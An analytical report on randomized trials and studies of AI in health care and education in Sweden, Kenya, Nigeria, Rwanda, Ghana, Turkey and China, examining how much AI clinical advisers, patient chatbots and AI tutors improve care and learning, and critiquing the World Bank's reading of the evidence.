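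*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Swedish trial in which about 106,000 women had breast X-rays. Radiologists worked with AI to read some of the women's images, while two radiologists read the others without it. Screening with AI caught 80.5 percent of cancers, against 73.8 percent without it, and raised no more false alarms. Interim results had also shown that AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent, according to a January 2026 report by the medical news site ecancer.

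The Swedish researchers also counted cancers diagnosed between screenings. These are closer to a health outcome than completed visits are, because screening failed to catch them. They were 12 percent less common with AI, but even with 106,000 women, that difference could have been due to chance.

The Swedish trial doesn't show how well AI would work in poorer countries, where the results could be better or worse. Sweden had two radiologists to read each image, so AI could improve only on an already good service. Where there is one radiologist per million people, there may be nobody to read the image without AI, so even mediocre software could find many more sick people. Their recovery would depend on treatment, which is much easier to get in Sweden than in Malawi.

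## Trials of language models and chatbots in health care

A language model that advises health workers processes the notes of a whole consultation and comments on the diagnosis, the tests and the prescription, a much wider task than answering one question about an X-ray. The World Bank calls this use "not yet a priority", and the trials in Kenya and Nigeria mostly support that judgement. Doctors who read the health workers' notes thought AI had improved them. But patients in Kenya did not measurably do better, and doctors in Nigeria who had examined the same patients saw little improvement.

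### How a model advises a health worker

The tools in both countries worked in roughly the same way:

1. The health worker questions and examines the patient, then types the symptoms, findings and a plan into an electronic record.
2. The software sends the record to a language model along with a prompt, a set of standing instructions about the clinic, its treatment guidelines and the tests it can run.
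3. The model returns warnings or advice.
4. The health worker changes the plan or leaves it alone.

Each step can fail. The model has no information about symptoms that the health worker didn't ask about or write down. The prompt may include the national guidelines but omit that malaria is rare at that time of year. The advice may be wrong, or it may arrive after the patient has left for the pharmacy. The health worker may ignore good advice or follow bad advice.

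Penda Health, a social enterprise that runs clinics in Nairobi, ran into several of these problems while building its tool, AI Consult. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how the tool developed. The first version, from February 2024, gave feedback only when a clinician clicked a button, and clinicians used it in about 60 percent of visits. The second version runs automatically whenever the clinician finishes a section of the record. It shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell for moderate concerns, and for serious ones a red pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

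Penda first ran the model when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Answers also slowed down when many clinicians began using the tool at once, and engineers had to rework the software to get the average wait below three seconds.

### Two studies at Penda Health

Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. From January to April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o, to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians at 15 clinics. OpenAI paid for the study, and its staff helped with the analysis and writing. OpenAI also selected the 108 doctors who rated the notes from 5,666 of the nearly 40,000 visits without knowing which clinicians had AI Consult.

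According to these raters, clinicians with AI made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply treatment errors in about 49 percent of visits with AI and 57 percent without it. When two doctors rated the same visit, they agreed on whether it contained a treatment error only modestly more often than expected by chance.

The raters also saw only the notes. AI Consult encourages clinicians to write more, and by the end of the study their typical note was about 600 characters long, compared with 490 without AI. Some of the apparent improvement could therefore reflect fuller notes rather than better care. The largest drop, 32 percent, was in history-taking errors, where fuller notes would help most. When OpenAI's models did the rating, the reduction in treatment errors grew to about 20 percent. Korom and colleagues concede that the reduction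 may have been larger because a language model had also checked the notes as clinicians wrote them.

Penda phoned patients eight days after their visits. Of those whose clinician had AI, 3.8 percent were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent of the others. The difference could easily be due to chance, and only about four in ten patients answered. Patients' choices are also an unreliable guide to quality. Those who had received inappropriate medicine were less likely to seek care elsewhere, presumably because they had got the medicine they wanted.

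AI Consult also made visits longer: the typical visit lasted 16.4 minutes with it and 13.0 without. At that pace, a tool meant to ease staff shortages would reduce the number of patients a clinician could see in a full day by about a fifth.

A second study at Penda better tests whether patients benefit. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics between April and July 2025. The model was again GPT-4o, in a May 2025 release. The Kenya Medical Research Institute's program with the Wellcome Trust led the trial alongside other institutions. The Gates Foundation funded the trial, and PATH, a global health nonprofit, was the sponsor. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits but had no role in the trial. Two authors hold stock options in Penda.

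The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with the same symptoms, needing emergency care, and being harmed by a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription. Kenyan family doctors decided which cases counted as failures without knowing whether the clinician had access to AI.

| Outcome | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analyzed | 4,654 | 4,693 |
| Treatment failures | 94 (2.0%) | 102 (2.2%) |
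| Deaths and hospital admissions | 17 | 14 |
| Patients with fever who got correct antibiotic treatment, including none | 79 of 170 | 61 of 145 |
| Malaria drugs prescribed without a positive test | 7 of 29 | 6 of 30 |
| Median length of consultation | 11 minutes | 11 minutes |

Treatment failure was slightly more common with AI, but the two groups were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic supplied 23 percent of the patients in the AI group and 9 percent of those in the other group. After adjusting for clinic and clinician, Agweyu and colleagues estimate that AI lowered the odds of failure by 23 percent, with a plausible range from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher. That amounts to about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, and possibly none. A large benefit is unlikely, but a small one is possible. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures,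 which is a large effect to expect from advice that clinicians could ignore.

The notes improved in this trial too. Doctors reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis or treatment plan were about 70 percent higher with AI. The University of Birmingham, where several of the authors work, headlined its announcement "AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial". Bilal Mateen, an author of the study and PATH's chief AI officer, was more guarded. In remarks published by epocrates, a medical reference service, he called the step from better decisions to patient benefit "much more challenging".

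The World Bank credits the Kenyan tool with better adherence to guidelines, "such as those for drug choice or dosage". The reviewers' ratings support this, but the trial's checks on antibiotics and malaria drugs found no clear difference. The evidence that the tool improves notes is strong, but the evidence that it improves prescribing is weaker. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, more than the four cents that the model cost. However, Agweyu and colleagues ran that analysis only after seeing the main results, and the four cents excludes the cost of the rest of the system.

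The trial may understate what AI Consult could do elsewhere. Penda already ran regular audits and gave its clinicians feedback, so it had less room to improve than most clinics. Many clinicians in the comparison group had probably used the tool before, because Penda introduced the first version in 2024 and the trial began four days after the earlier study ended. In that study, the share of visits in which the clinician's first draft set off a red alert fell from 45 to 35 percent among clinicians with AI. If these clinicians learned from the alerts, some may have applied those lessons while in the trial's comparison group.

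### A doctor's second examination in Nigeria

Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery*, avoided the problem of judging care from notes by having a doctor examine every patient as well. The team came from three American universities, the World Bank and EHA Clinics, which runs the two private clinics in Kano where the study took place. The Gates Foundation and the World Bank funded the study. The paper doesn't name the model that gave the advice, but the study ended in May 2025, so the model dates from then or earlier.

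At each of 660 visits, a community health worker with a three-year diploma saw the patient, wrote a plan, read the model's feedback and wrote a revised plan. A doctor then examined the patient from scratch and provided the treatment, which protected patients from bad advice. The doctor later rated the health worker's two plans without being told which was which. Because patients received the doctor's treatment, the study compared only the plans and could not show whether the model's feedback helped anyone recover faster.

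The health workers changed the prescription for 54 percent of patients after using the tool, and after 95 percent of visits they said that it had helped them provide better care. But the doctors found something wrong with 64 percent of the original plans and 63 percent of the revised ones. A needed diagnosis was missing from 43 percent of plans both before and after revision. Missing medicines became slightly less common, but useless tests rose from 8 to 10 per 100 patients, even though the researchers had written the prompt to discourage them. There was also weak evidence that the tool prevented a few very serious errors.

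The researchers also offered laboratory tests for malaria, urinary infection and anemia to patients with relevant symptoms, which let them count the cases that each plan would have missed:

| Condition | Patients who tested positive | Original plan included the test | Revised plan included the test | Doctor's plan included the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria | 15 | 13 | 12 | 9 |
| Urinary infection | 15 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
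| Anemia | 49 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

With AI, the health workers asked for 27 more anemia tests, which would have caught one more case. They would still have missed 44 cases, compared with 45 for the doctors. The doctors also planned malaria tests for fewer of the infected patients than the health workers did, though they ordered less than half as many malaria tests in all. A plan closer to the doctor's was therefore not always better, which weakens the study's other comparisons, many of which treat the doctor as the standard.

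Care got worse with AI in only one malaria case, where the health worker misunderstood the model's advice. The advice was to make sure the test was positive before starting treatment, but the health worker deleted the test and kept the drug.

Three academic doctors who read only the notes gave a much more favorable verdict. The researchers had picked 59 patients for them, mostly cases with large errors or large changes between the plans. The academics found errors in 63 percent of the original plans and 48 percent of the revised ones, while the doctors at the clinics had found errors in 93 percent and 90 percent for the same patients.

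Much of this disagreement was about high blood pressure. The model's instructions were to treat it as a low priority unless the patient had signs of a serious heart condition. Yet the sample reply that Abaluck and colleagues print, for a woman with a painful joint, begins with advice to recheck and manage her blood pressure. So the academics may have credited the model for advice that went against its instructions. They may also have been right, because untreated high blood pressure can cause harm years later. The doctors at the clinics may have cared more about the complaint that brought the patient in, or doubted that the patient would stay on treatment.

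In the abstract of the World Bank's edition of the paper, Abaluck and colleagues conclude that AI support for frontline health workers is "not yet a public health priority" in developing countries, almost the same words as in Chapter 5 of the World Bank's report. In the edition from the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organization, they write only that current models seem able to improve some aspects of care modestly. Two clinics are a narrow basis for a worldwide recommendation, though the much larger Kenyan trial supports the same conclusion.

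### Telling good advice from bad

Developers often rely on a human check to catch AI's mistakes, and the Nigerian study allows a close look at how well that works. The model made about 3.8 recommendations per patient. Abaluck and colleagues used GPT-5, a newer OpenAI model, to sort them. About 53 percent would have brought the health worker's plan closer to the doctor's, 35 percent would have taken it further away, and the rest were unclear. Their averages show how often the health workers followed each kind:

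| Subject of the recommendation | Followed if closer to the doctor's plan | Followed if further from it |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions | 52% | 35% |
| Laboratory tests | 48% | 45% |
| Advice for the patient | 34% | 11% |
| History and examination | 24% | 23% |
| All recommendations | 37% | 34% |

The bottom row supports the World Bank's statement that the health workers were "not effective at distinguishing good from bad advice", but it makes them look worse than they were. Much of the good advice was to ask more questions or examine the patient again, which they seldom did whether the advice was good or bad. They did noticeably better than chance on prescriptions, and their main weakness was with advice about tests.

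The health workers recorded an AI error in only 0.5 percent of visits, perhaps because they had to write an explanation for each error they recorded. But when they left the study, more than half agreed that the tool had made errors.

Clinicians in Kenya had the opposite problem. Agweyu and colleagues asked their panel of doctors to review 1,000 cases in which AI Consult had raised a red alert. The panel judged 92 percent of the outputs mostly or entirely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20 percent of cases, partly in 57 percent and not at all in 23 percent, and the panel considered their choice unjustified in 72 percent. The two countries' figures are not strictly comparable, since the Kenyan panel had not examined the patients. Penda's alerts might be rated lower if they were checked against the judgment of a doctor who had.

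Ignoring an alert can be very dangerous. During the first Penda study, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after AI Consult had repeatedly recommended oxygen. Korom and colleagues could not establish whether the clinician saw the alerts, which did not yet display reliably. A young adult with chest pain also died after seeing a clinician who did not have access to the AI. The software, running in the background where the clinician could not see it, had recommended a closer examination of the heart and lungs.

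Good management can improve how clinicians respond to the alerts. In the first month, clinicians with AI left a red alert unresolved in 35 to 40 percent of visits, about the same rate as those who couldn't see the alerts. Penda then appointed high-performing colleagues as coaches and showed each clinician with AI how they ranked among their peers. The AI group's rate dropped to 20 percent, and the reduction in treatment errors grew from 4 to 13 percent. In the later trial, Agweyu and colleagues added no incentives to use the tool, which may partly explain why it had so little effect on patients.

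### Why exam results don't carry over to clinics

By 2024, language models could diagnose written practice cases about as well as general physicians. They also do well on real questions if someone types them out. Rutunda and colleagues (2026) worked with 101 community health workers in Rwanda to collect more than 5,000 clinical questions for *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low resource settings*. The models generally gave better answers than local clinicians, at far lower cost, though they did slightly worse in the local language. In Nigeria, Moosa, Malumi and colleagues had 36 doctors, nurses and community health workers answer patients' questions with and without ChatGPT for *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers' Responses to Patient Inquiries*. Clinicians and patients rated the answers written with ChatGPT as more accurate and complete.

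Working in a clinic is harder than answering exam questions or practice cases. Much of a health worker's job is deciding which facts matter and writing them down, which is already done in a practice case. Clinic visits also have no answer key, and the doctors who rated Penda's visits often couldn't agree on whether the treatment was wrong. Finally, practice cases usually include something to find, but only 2.6 percent of patients in the Kano study, which took place in the dry season, had malaria, so the difficulty was to recognize the few who needed a test.

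Exams also don't test what happens after a good answer, when someone in a clinic has to act on it. According to the Borgen Project, the Rwandan test imitated a health worker who phones a senior colleague and accepts the first reply, and its researchers acknowledged that real cases often take some back-and-forth.

Abaluck and colleagues tried to measure how much poor notes contributed to the problem. They replaced the health worker's description of each patient with the doctor's and ran the model again. The advice on laboratory tests improved. Recommendations that agreed with the doctor rose from 0.37 to 0.47 per patient, and those that disagreed fell from 0.49 to 0.42. The advice on prescriptions hardly changed. Better notes would help, but the model would still have made more than one recommendation per patient that led away from the doctor's plan.

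A second Rwandan study gave language models recordings instead of notes. Shimelash and colleagues (2026) recorded community health workers' consultations and tested whether the models could identify which patients needed a referral. PATH's *New study examines how generative AI can assist community health workers* describes the recording tool, a smartphone version of the health workers' electronic record. According to the World Bank, nearly a quarter of the recordings were inaudible or incomplete, so even a good model would have lacked a proper account of those patients.

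### Chatbots that patients use

The World Bank is more positive about chatbots that talk to patients directly, without relying on a health worker's notes. These chatbots often have a simpler task, and patients might otherwise get no service.

Mental health care is a good example because trained therapists are scarce. Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez (2026) evaluated a chatbot in Mexico that guides users through exercises from cognitive behavioral therapy, a treatment that teaches people to change unhelpful thoughts and habits. The World Bank concludes from their work that such a tool can improve mental health at low cost. Most trials of image-reading software, by contrast, either did not measure health outcomes or found no improvement in them. The chatbot's task is also narrower than checking prescriptions for every kind of illness.

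The World Bank also cites two 2025 studies, by Hou and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues, as evidence that chatbots with information about vaccines can significantly increase vaccination. Vaccination is strictly a process outcome, but it is a good one because earlier trials have shown that the vaccines prevent disease. A chatbot that persuades more people to get vaccinated therefore very probably improves health, while better notes may not.

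PROMPTS, the Kenyan text service for pregnant women and new mothers, has also had a randomized trial, in 40 health facilities. It found small gains in what mothers knew and how well they prepared for birth. But the trial tested the whole service, including its reminders and the staff who answer questions, so the gains might have come from reminders that involved no AI.

A clinical officer at Penda can overrule AI Consult, but a mother who asks a chatbot about bleeding at night may have nobody to check the answer. The case for patient chatbots is therefore stronger when they encourage a vaccination or guide an exercise than when they decide whether someone is seriously ill.

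### Whether stronger models would help

The best models of late 2026 are far more capable than GPT-4o. Agweyu and colleagues expected newer versions to reason better and described their results as a benchmark for their time.

A stronger model would probably have helped more in Nigeria than in Kenya. In Nigeria, almost half of the recommendations did not bring the plan closer to the doctor's, and the model seems to have disregarded its instructions on blood pressure. Newer models should do better in both respects. Some improvements don't require a newer model. For example, the clinic could add the current malaria rate to the prompt.

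In Kenya, the doctors already considered 92 percent of the reviewed outputs sound. Perfect advice would have made little difference while clinicians fully followed only one alert in five. In the first Penda study, the reduction in treatment errors tripled without a change of model, although Penda also improved the software's speed and prompts in the first month. Penda chose GPT-4o for speed over reasoning ability because feedback has to arrive while the patient is still there. A weaker model that answers in three seconds might therefore do more good than a better one that takes a minute.

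New models could also ask the health worker for missing facts before suggesting anything, instead of commenting on a finished note. That would address the weakest part of the process, but it would take time, and the Nigerian health workers seldom acted on advice to ask more questions.

Researchers could test part of this cheaply by running the saved notes from Kano through a current model and comparing its advice with the doctors' plans. Agweyu and colleagues also intend to release data from 2,000 Kenyan visits within a year of publication. A rerun would show whether the advice has improved, but not whether clinicians would follow it or patients would recover. Agweyu's team estimates that detecting a modest change in deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

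A project of that size is already planned. In January 2026, before the Kenyan results came out, the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced a $50 million program to bring AI tools to primary care workers in 1,000 clinics, The Borgen Project reported. If the clinics received the tools in random order, the program could also serve as the missing trial. Penda's clinics each enrolled about 600 patients in 12 weeks. Even at a tenth of that rate, 1,000 clinics would enroll 100,000 patients in about five months.

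## Trials of AI tutors and tools for teachers

Outcomes are easier to measure in schools than in clinics because every pupil can take a test. Few patients in a trial die or go blind, so researchers often count visits or rate notes instead. Trials of AI tutors have measured learning directly, and two in West Africa found large gains. In both, however, the pupils with AI also got extra practice in the subject. When researchers in Turkey gave all pupils the same amount of time, those with a carefully designed AI tutor did no better than those with a textbook, and those with an ordinary chatbot did worse.

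### How an AI tutor works

Rori, the mathematics tutor in Ghana, uses the messaging app WhatsApp to set exercises, check answers and decide what a pupil should do next. *Effective and Scalable Math Support* (Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues, 2024) describes a curriculum of more than 500 short lessons, each with a brief explanation and practice questions. A pupil who gets stuck receives a hint first and then a worked solution. Language models interpret what pupils type, so they can answer or ask questions in ordinary words instead of choosing from a menu.

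The tutor in Nigeria was Microsoft Copilot, a general chatbot that ran on GPT-4 at the time and had no lessons of its own. For each topic, teachers gave pupils a prompt that told Copilot to act as a tutor and help them think instead of giving them answers. Copilot then adjusted its explanations to what the pupils wrote. With this approach, a school system doesn't have to write exercises at every level of difficulty, but a general chatbot has no answer key, so it can teach mistakes.

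Both tools try to teach each pupil at the right level. Fewer than 15 percent of African pupils reach minimum proficiency in mathematics by the end of middle school, according to figures cited by Henkel and colleagues, and most sit through lessons that are too hard for them. A child who can't yet subtract gets little from a lesson on long division, and a teacher with a large class can't easily go back to subtraction. A method called Teaching at the Right Level tests children and groups them by what they know instead of by age. It raised scores in trials in India, Kenya and Botswana, but it requires trained staff and a different timetable.

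Software can match work to each pupil's level, and it did so before chatbots existed. In India, an after-school program with adaptive software raised scores by 0.37 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.23 in Hindi in four and a half months. In *Education Technology*, a review of the research, Singh, Navarro-Sola and Oreopoulos (2025) list regular practice at the right level among the reasons such programs work. The review also found that handing out laptops or tablets without changing the teaching rarely helps and sometimes does harm, according to IIES's *EdTech boosts learning only when paired with strong pedagogy* (2025).

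### Extra practice in Ghana and Nigeria

The Rori trial took place in 11 schools run by Rising Academies, the network that created the tutor. Henkel and colleagues randomly chose five of the schools to use Rori for two half-hour sessions a week during study hall, while the other six carried on as usual. Pupils took the same 35-question test in February and August 2023. The average number of correct answers rose from 20.3 to 25.4 in the schools with Rori and from 20.2 to 22.3 in the others. Pupils with Rori therefore improved by about three questions more, or 0.36 standard deviations, which is a large gain for a tutor that takes an hour a week and costs about five dollars per pupil a year.

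The result is less certain than the paper suggests. The trial randomized 11 schools, but Henkel and colleagues calculated statistical significance as if it had randomized 477 individual pupils. Pupils at the same school share teachers and a principal, so their progress tends to be similar. If differences between schools accounted for only a tenth of the variation in progress, the margin of error would more than double and the result would be borderline.

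Many pupils also missed the second test, 100 of 336 (30 percent) in the Rori schools and 60 of 301 (20 percent) in the others. The pupils who missed it had scored lower than their classmates on the first test. Henkel and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter because they measured each pupil's progress and not the final score, but it would matter if the missing pupils were also slower to improve.

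*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) studied a larger program at nine public schools in Benin City, Nigeria. In June and July 2024, pupils aged about 15 could attend twelve 90-minute English sessions after school. Each pair shared a computer while a teacher kept them on task. About half of those eligible signed up, and a lottery decided who got a place.

On the final test, the winners scored 0.24 standard deviations higher in English, which the researchers had chosen as the main outcome, and 0.31 higher overall. The World Bank's chart of results shows the 0.31 but not the 0.24. But the full test included questions about AI and digital skills, and the first session had introduced the winners to Copilot. The most convincing figure is the 0.21 they gained on the regular school exam, which the schools set themselves and which covered far more than the twelve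 sessions had.

Dropout was a bigger problem here than in Ghana. Only 64 percent of the lottery's winners and 50 percent of the losers took the final test. De Simone and colleagues recalculated the effect under pessimistic assumptions about the missing pupils, and it stayed positive. But the effect depends heavily on Idia College, a large school that supplied a third of the sample. Without it, the gain on the whole test falls from 0.31 to 0.16, and the margin of error includes zero. San Martin and Sajid (2025), in *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, a check for the World Bank with the same title as the study, reproduced every table and chart. This rules out calculation errors but not bias from the missing pupils.

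Pupils with better earlier grades and from better-off families gained more, although the others gained too. For some of the poorer pupils, this was one of their first times using a computer. Among Kenyan business owners given an AI adviser, those who started out ahead also gained the most.

### Separating the tool from the time

Both African trials compared practice with AI to no extra practice. The Nigerian pupils were offered 18 hours of supervised English that the others didn't get, and the same time with a teacher and a workbook would presumably have produced some of the gain. De Simone and colleagues think this explains little of it, because tutoring by people has small effects unless the groups are very small, and their sessions averaged 30 pupils. They may be right, but they also recommend a trial in which some pupils get extra tutoring from teachers without technology. That would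 help a ministry that can keep schools open in the afternoon decide whether to buy computers as well.

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a British trial with a more useful comparison, between AI and the human tutors it might assist. The trial randomly assigned pupils who needed help with mathematics on a learning platform to prewritten hints, a human tutor, or Google's LearnLM model supervised by a human tutor. But a country short of teachers can't provide a supervisor for every conversation.

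Another way to avoid the problem is to use the software during ordinary lessons. Lopez and Pineda (2026), in *Improving Student Outcomes through Adaptive Learning Platforms*, tested this in the Dominican Republic and concluded that adaptive software in the classroom can improve learning at scale. Classes that were also offered tutoring used the software less, and the two together were not reliably better than one alone. Because the software adapts exercises to the pupil, the result is stronger evidence for teaching at the right level than for chatbots.

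### The Turkish trial

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial that gave AI tutors to high school pupils in Turkey without adding lesson time. Nearly 1,000 pupils from about 50 classes at one large school took part in the autumn of 2023. *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning by acting as a crutch* (Dolan, 2026), an article for the news site PsyPost, describes the four 90-minute mathematics sessions. In each, a teacher explained the topic, and the pupils practiced and then took an exam without notes or computers.

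The three groups differed only in how they practiced. One used textbooks and notes. Another used GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. The third used GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model but had the correct solutions to the problems and instructions from teachers to give hints instead of answers.

| Compared with pupils who had only textbooks and notes | GPT Base | GPT Tutor |
|---|---|---|
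| Marks on practice problems | 48% higher | 127% higher |
| Marks on the exam, without AI | 17% lower | No clear difference |

Most pupils with GPT Base asked it for the answer and copied its mistakes, although its answers were right only 51 percent of the time. They wrongly believed they had learned as much as everyone else. Those with GPT Tutor wrongly believed they had done better on the exam than the others. Pupils' opinions of an AI tutor are about as unreliable as the Nigerian health workers' opinions of their AI adviser. A school that surveys its pupils instead of testing them could easily buy the wrong product.

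The World Bank concludes from this trial that safeguards prevent the harm. They did here, but pupils who used the safeguarded tutor learned no more than those who used a textbook. The trial can't show which safeguard mattered, because GPT Tutor used both hints and correct solutions. Today's models would make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics than GPT-4 did in 2023, so pupils would see fewer wrong answers, but they might be even more tempted to copy.

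Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, told Dolan that they had tested a single tool with fairly simple instructions. Everyone in a class using GPT Tutor also worked on the same problems, although the main argument for tutoring is that it matches the work to each pupil's level. Two of the researchers have since worked with Chung and colleagues (2026) to test a chatbot that chooses the next problem for each pupil. According to the World Bank, pupils who used it learned substantially more than those without access, and disadvantaged pupils gained most.

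### What the average of 17 results contains

The World Bank's overall figure for AI tutoring, a gain of 0.12 standard deviations, comes from *Can EdTech Close Learning Gaps?* by Burneo, Dinarte-Diaz, Lopez and Molina (2026), one of the World Bank's background papers for its report. They combined 17 estimates from six studies in five countries. The World Bank prints the estimates one by one, so it is possible to regroup them:

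| Program | Number of estimates | Range | Simple average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saga Education, United States | 6 | 0.04 to 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Vocabulary and reading tutor, United States | 4 | −0.01 to 0.55 | 0.16 |
| Copilot, Nigeria | 2 | 0.21 to 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Reading chatbot, China | 2 | −0.06 to 0.19 | 0.07 |
| GPT Base and GPT Tutor, Turkey | 2 | −0.09 to −0.05 | −0.07 |
| Rori, Ghana | 1 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

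Ten of the 17 estimates come from the United States, and all ten predate ChatGPT. Six of them come from Saga Education, which alternates computer sessions with human tutoring, so its results are weak evidence of what software can do where tutors are scarce. Only three estimates come from Ghana and Nigeria.

The average of 0.12 is fairly stable, rising only to about 0.15 if each of the six studies counts once. However, it does not describe any particular product. A minister in West Africa could expect more than 0.12, since the three local estimates average 0.29, but one who plans to give pupils an ordinary chatbot without supervision should expect a negative effect.

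The Turkish entries are also puzzling. The chart shows the 17 percent fall in marks as a loss of only 0.09 standard deviations. Both figures can be correct only if the standard deviation was nearly twice the average mark, which is hardly possible on an exam with a maximum score. Perhaps Burneo and colleagues used a different measure of the exam results. A larger loss in the Turkish data would slightly lower the average effect.

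A gain of 0.12 is ordinary for a program meant to improve schools. De Simone and colleagues cite a review by Evans and Yuan (2022), who found a median gain of 0.10 across randomized trials of all kinds in developing countries' schools. Evans and Yuan also found that effects usually shrink as programs grow. AI tutoring therefore deserves priority over, say, better lesson plans only if it is cheaper or easier to expand.

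The World Bank warns that even 0.12 may be too high, because researchers are more likely to publish trials that worked. The NEPC, an education policy center at the University of Colorado, describes a review of many such pooled estimates of AI's effect on learning. The review found publication bias and extreme differences between studies, and concluded that the evidence did not yet justify concrete recommendations for schools.

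### Turning test scores into years of schooling

The World Bank's rate of 4.7 school years per standard deviation, which turns the average gain of 0.12 into 0.56 years, gives a surprising answer for Ghana:

0.36 × 4.7 ≈ 1.7 years

Elsewhere in its report, the World Bank puts Rori's effect at nearly one year, and Henkel and colleagues also say about one. The Nigerian figures disagree in the opposite direction:

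| Result | Gain in standard deviations | Years at the World Bank's rate | Years according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rori, Ghana | 0.36 | 1.7 | About 1 |
| Copilot, Nigeria, English questions | 0.24 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Copilot, Nigeria, whole test | 0.31 | 1.5 | 2 |

The results differ because the researchers used different estimates of how much pupils learn in an ordinary year, not because anyone miscalculated. In Ghana, pupils in schools without Rori improved by 2.1 questions in about seven months, so three additional questions are equal to roughly ten more months at the same pace. De Simone and colleagues assumed that pupils in Nigeria learn about 0.16 standard deviations a year, which is slower than the 0.21 implied by the World Bank's rate.

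The number of years of schooling that a test gain equals depends on how much pupils normally learn in a year. The less they learn, the more years the same gain equals, so a program can look spectacular mainly because the lessons around it are poor. Such conversions can still be useful for comparing programs within one country, as long as everyone uses the same rate. They also show how little some pupils learn in an ordinary year. But a Nigerian pupil who spent twelve afternoons with Copilot improved at some English topics and may know no more history or chemistry than before, so the conversion doesn't mean the pupil could skip a grade.

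Extrapolating further gives absurd results. De Simone and colleagues estimate that each session attended added 0.031 standard deviations, and they predict a gain of about 2.2 for a pupil who attended all 72 sessions in a school year. At the World Bank's conversion rate, that would equal more than ten years of schooling in one year. They base the prediction on the gains showing no sign of leveling off, but the program lasted six weeks, too short to show whether the gains would level off later in the year.

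The conversion doesn't show how long a gain lasts, either. De Simone and colleagues also express their result in years of high-quality schooling, meaning schooling in a top-performing country. They get 0.3 years if the effect lasts one year and 0.9 years if it lasts for the three years their pupils have left in school. They tested the pupils only around the end of the program, so either estimate could be right.

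### When pupils let AI do the work

Most pupils who use AI use a free chatbot on a phone, often for homework, rather than a tutor their school has chosen. In Spotlight 3, a short essay that follows Chapter 5, the World Bank warns that this could weaken the skills schoolwork is supposed to build. Some of the research it cites is limited. As the Bank points out, the strongest conclusions of one widely reported experiment on brain activity rested on data from just 18 people.

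The most alarming evidence comes from *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026), a study of 26,811 pupils aged roughly 12 to 18 in one Chinese county. It compared pupils' results before and after they started using AI with those of pupils who never used it. Within about six months, homework scores rose 18 percent and the average time per assignment fell from 64 minutes to 45, but scores on monthly exams, which pupils took without AI, fell 20 percent.

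The World Bank correctly reports that AI users scored 5 to 7 percent lower on the entrance exams for high school and college, but that average includes both pupils who had used AI for years and pupils who had just started. Strömberg and colleagues estimate losses of 24 percent on the high school exam and 18 percent on the college exam for pupils who had used it for at least two years. They think the damage builds up slowly because those exams cover several years of material.

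This study was not a randomized trial, so something else could have both led pupils to use AI and lowered their grades. In the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, Gabriel Demombynes, who manages the Bank's Human Capital Project, gives the example of parents who leave to work in another part of China. He doubts that this explains much, because the users had almost the same grades as everyone else before they started using AI, and only five pupils without AI ever had so large a drop. The Decoder's *A 26,000-student study shows AI's hidden learning cost* adds that the loss grew with use, from about 5 percent for up to an hour a week to 30 percent for five hours or more.

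The dates when pupils said they started using AI, which they reported from memory, are harder to explain. According to the World Bank, the losses were greatest among those who said they were using AI by October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. The two-year estimates also depend on pupils who said they had started by June 2023, when few in the county used AI and before the release of Doubao, later one of the most popular Chinese chatbots. Strömberg and colleagues accept that some pupils may have given too early a date, but argue that this would only make the decline look slower. Their argument does not explain what those early users were using for their homework. The average effect on monthly exams is more reliable than the two-year figures because it draws on many later users.

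Demombynes compares the fall of 1.4 standard deviations in monthly exam scores with the gain of 0.31 in Nigeria. This exaggerates the difference because Strömberg and colleagues averaged each pupil's marks across seven to nine subjects, which narrows the spread and makes any change look larger. Measured against the spread within a single subject, the loss is about half as big. That would still be more than twice the Nigerian gain, and the loss came from tools that pupils use without any government program.

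About four in five AI users seem to have had a chatbot do their homework, since they finished faster than even the quickest pupils without AI. Users who spent as long on homework as non-users got similar exam results, which the World Bank finds encouraging. But *The 50 Percent Problem*, an essay critical of AI in schools, quotes Strömberg as saying that hardly any users kept spending that long on homework. More than five months after starting, only four spent over 65 minutes on an assignment. The study therefore provides little evidence about what happens when hardworking pupils use AI.

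Other research suggests that AI's effect on learning depends a good deal on how students use it. Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, also found that students using generative AI spent less time on mathematics problems and learned less from them. By contrast, Reyes, of Middlebury College in the United States, reports a randomized experiment with 211 undergraduates in which students learned more with AI and kept the gains a week later. Students who asked the AI to explain ideas wrote better essays without it a week later, while those who had it write text for them produced better essays only while they had access.

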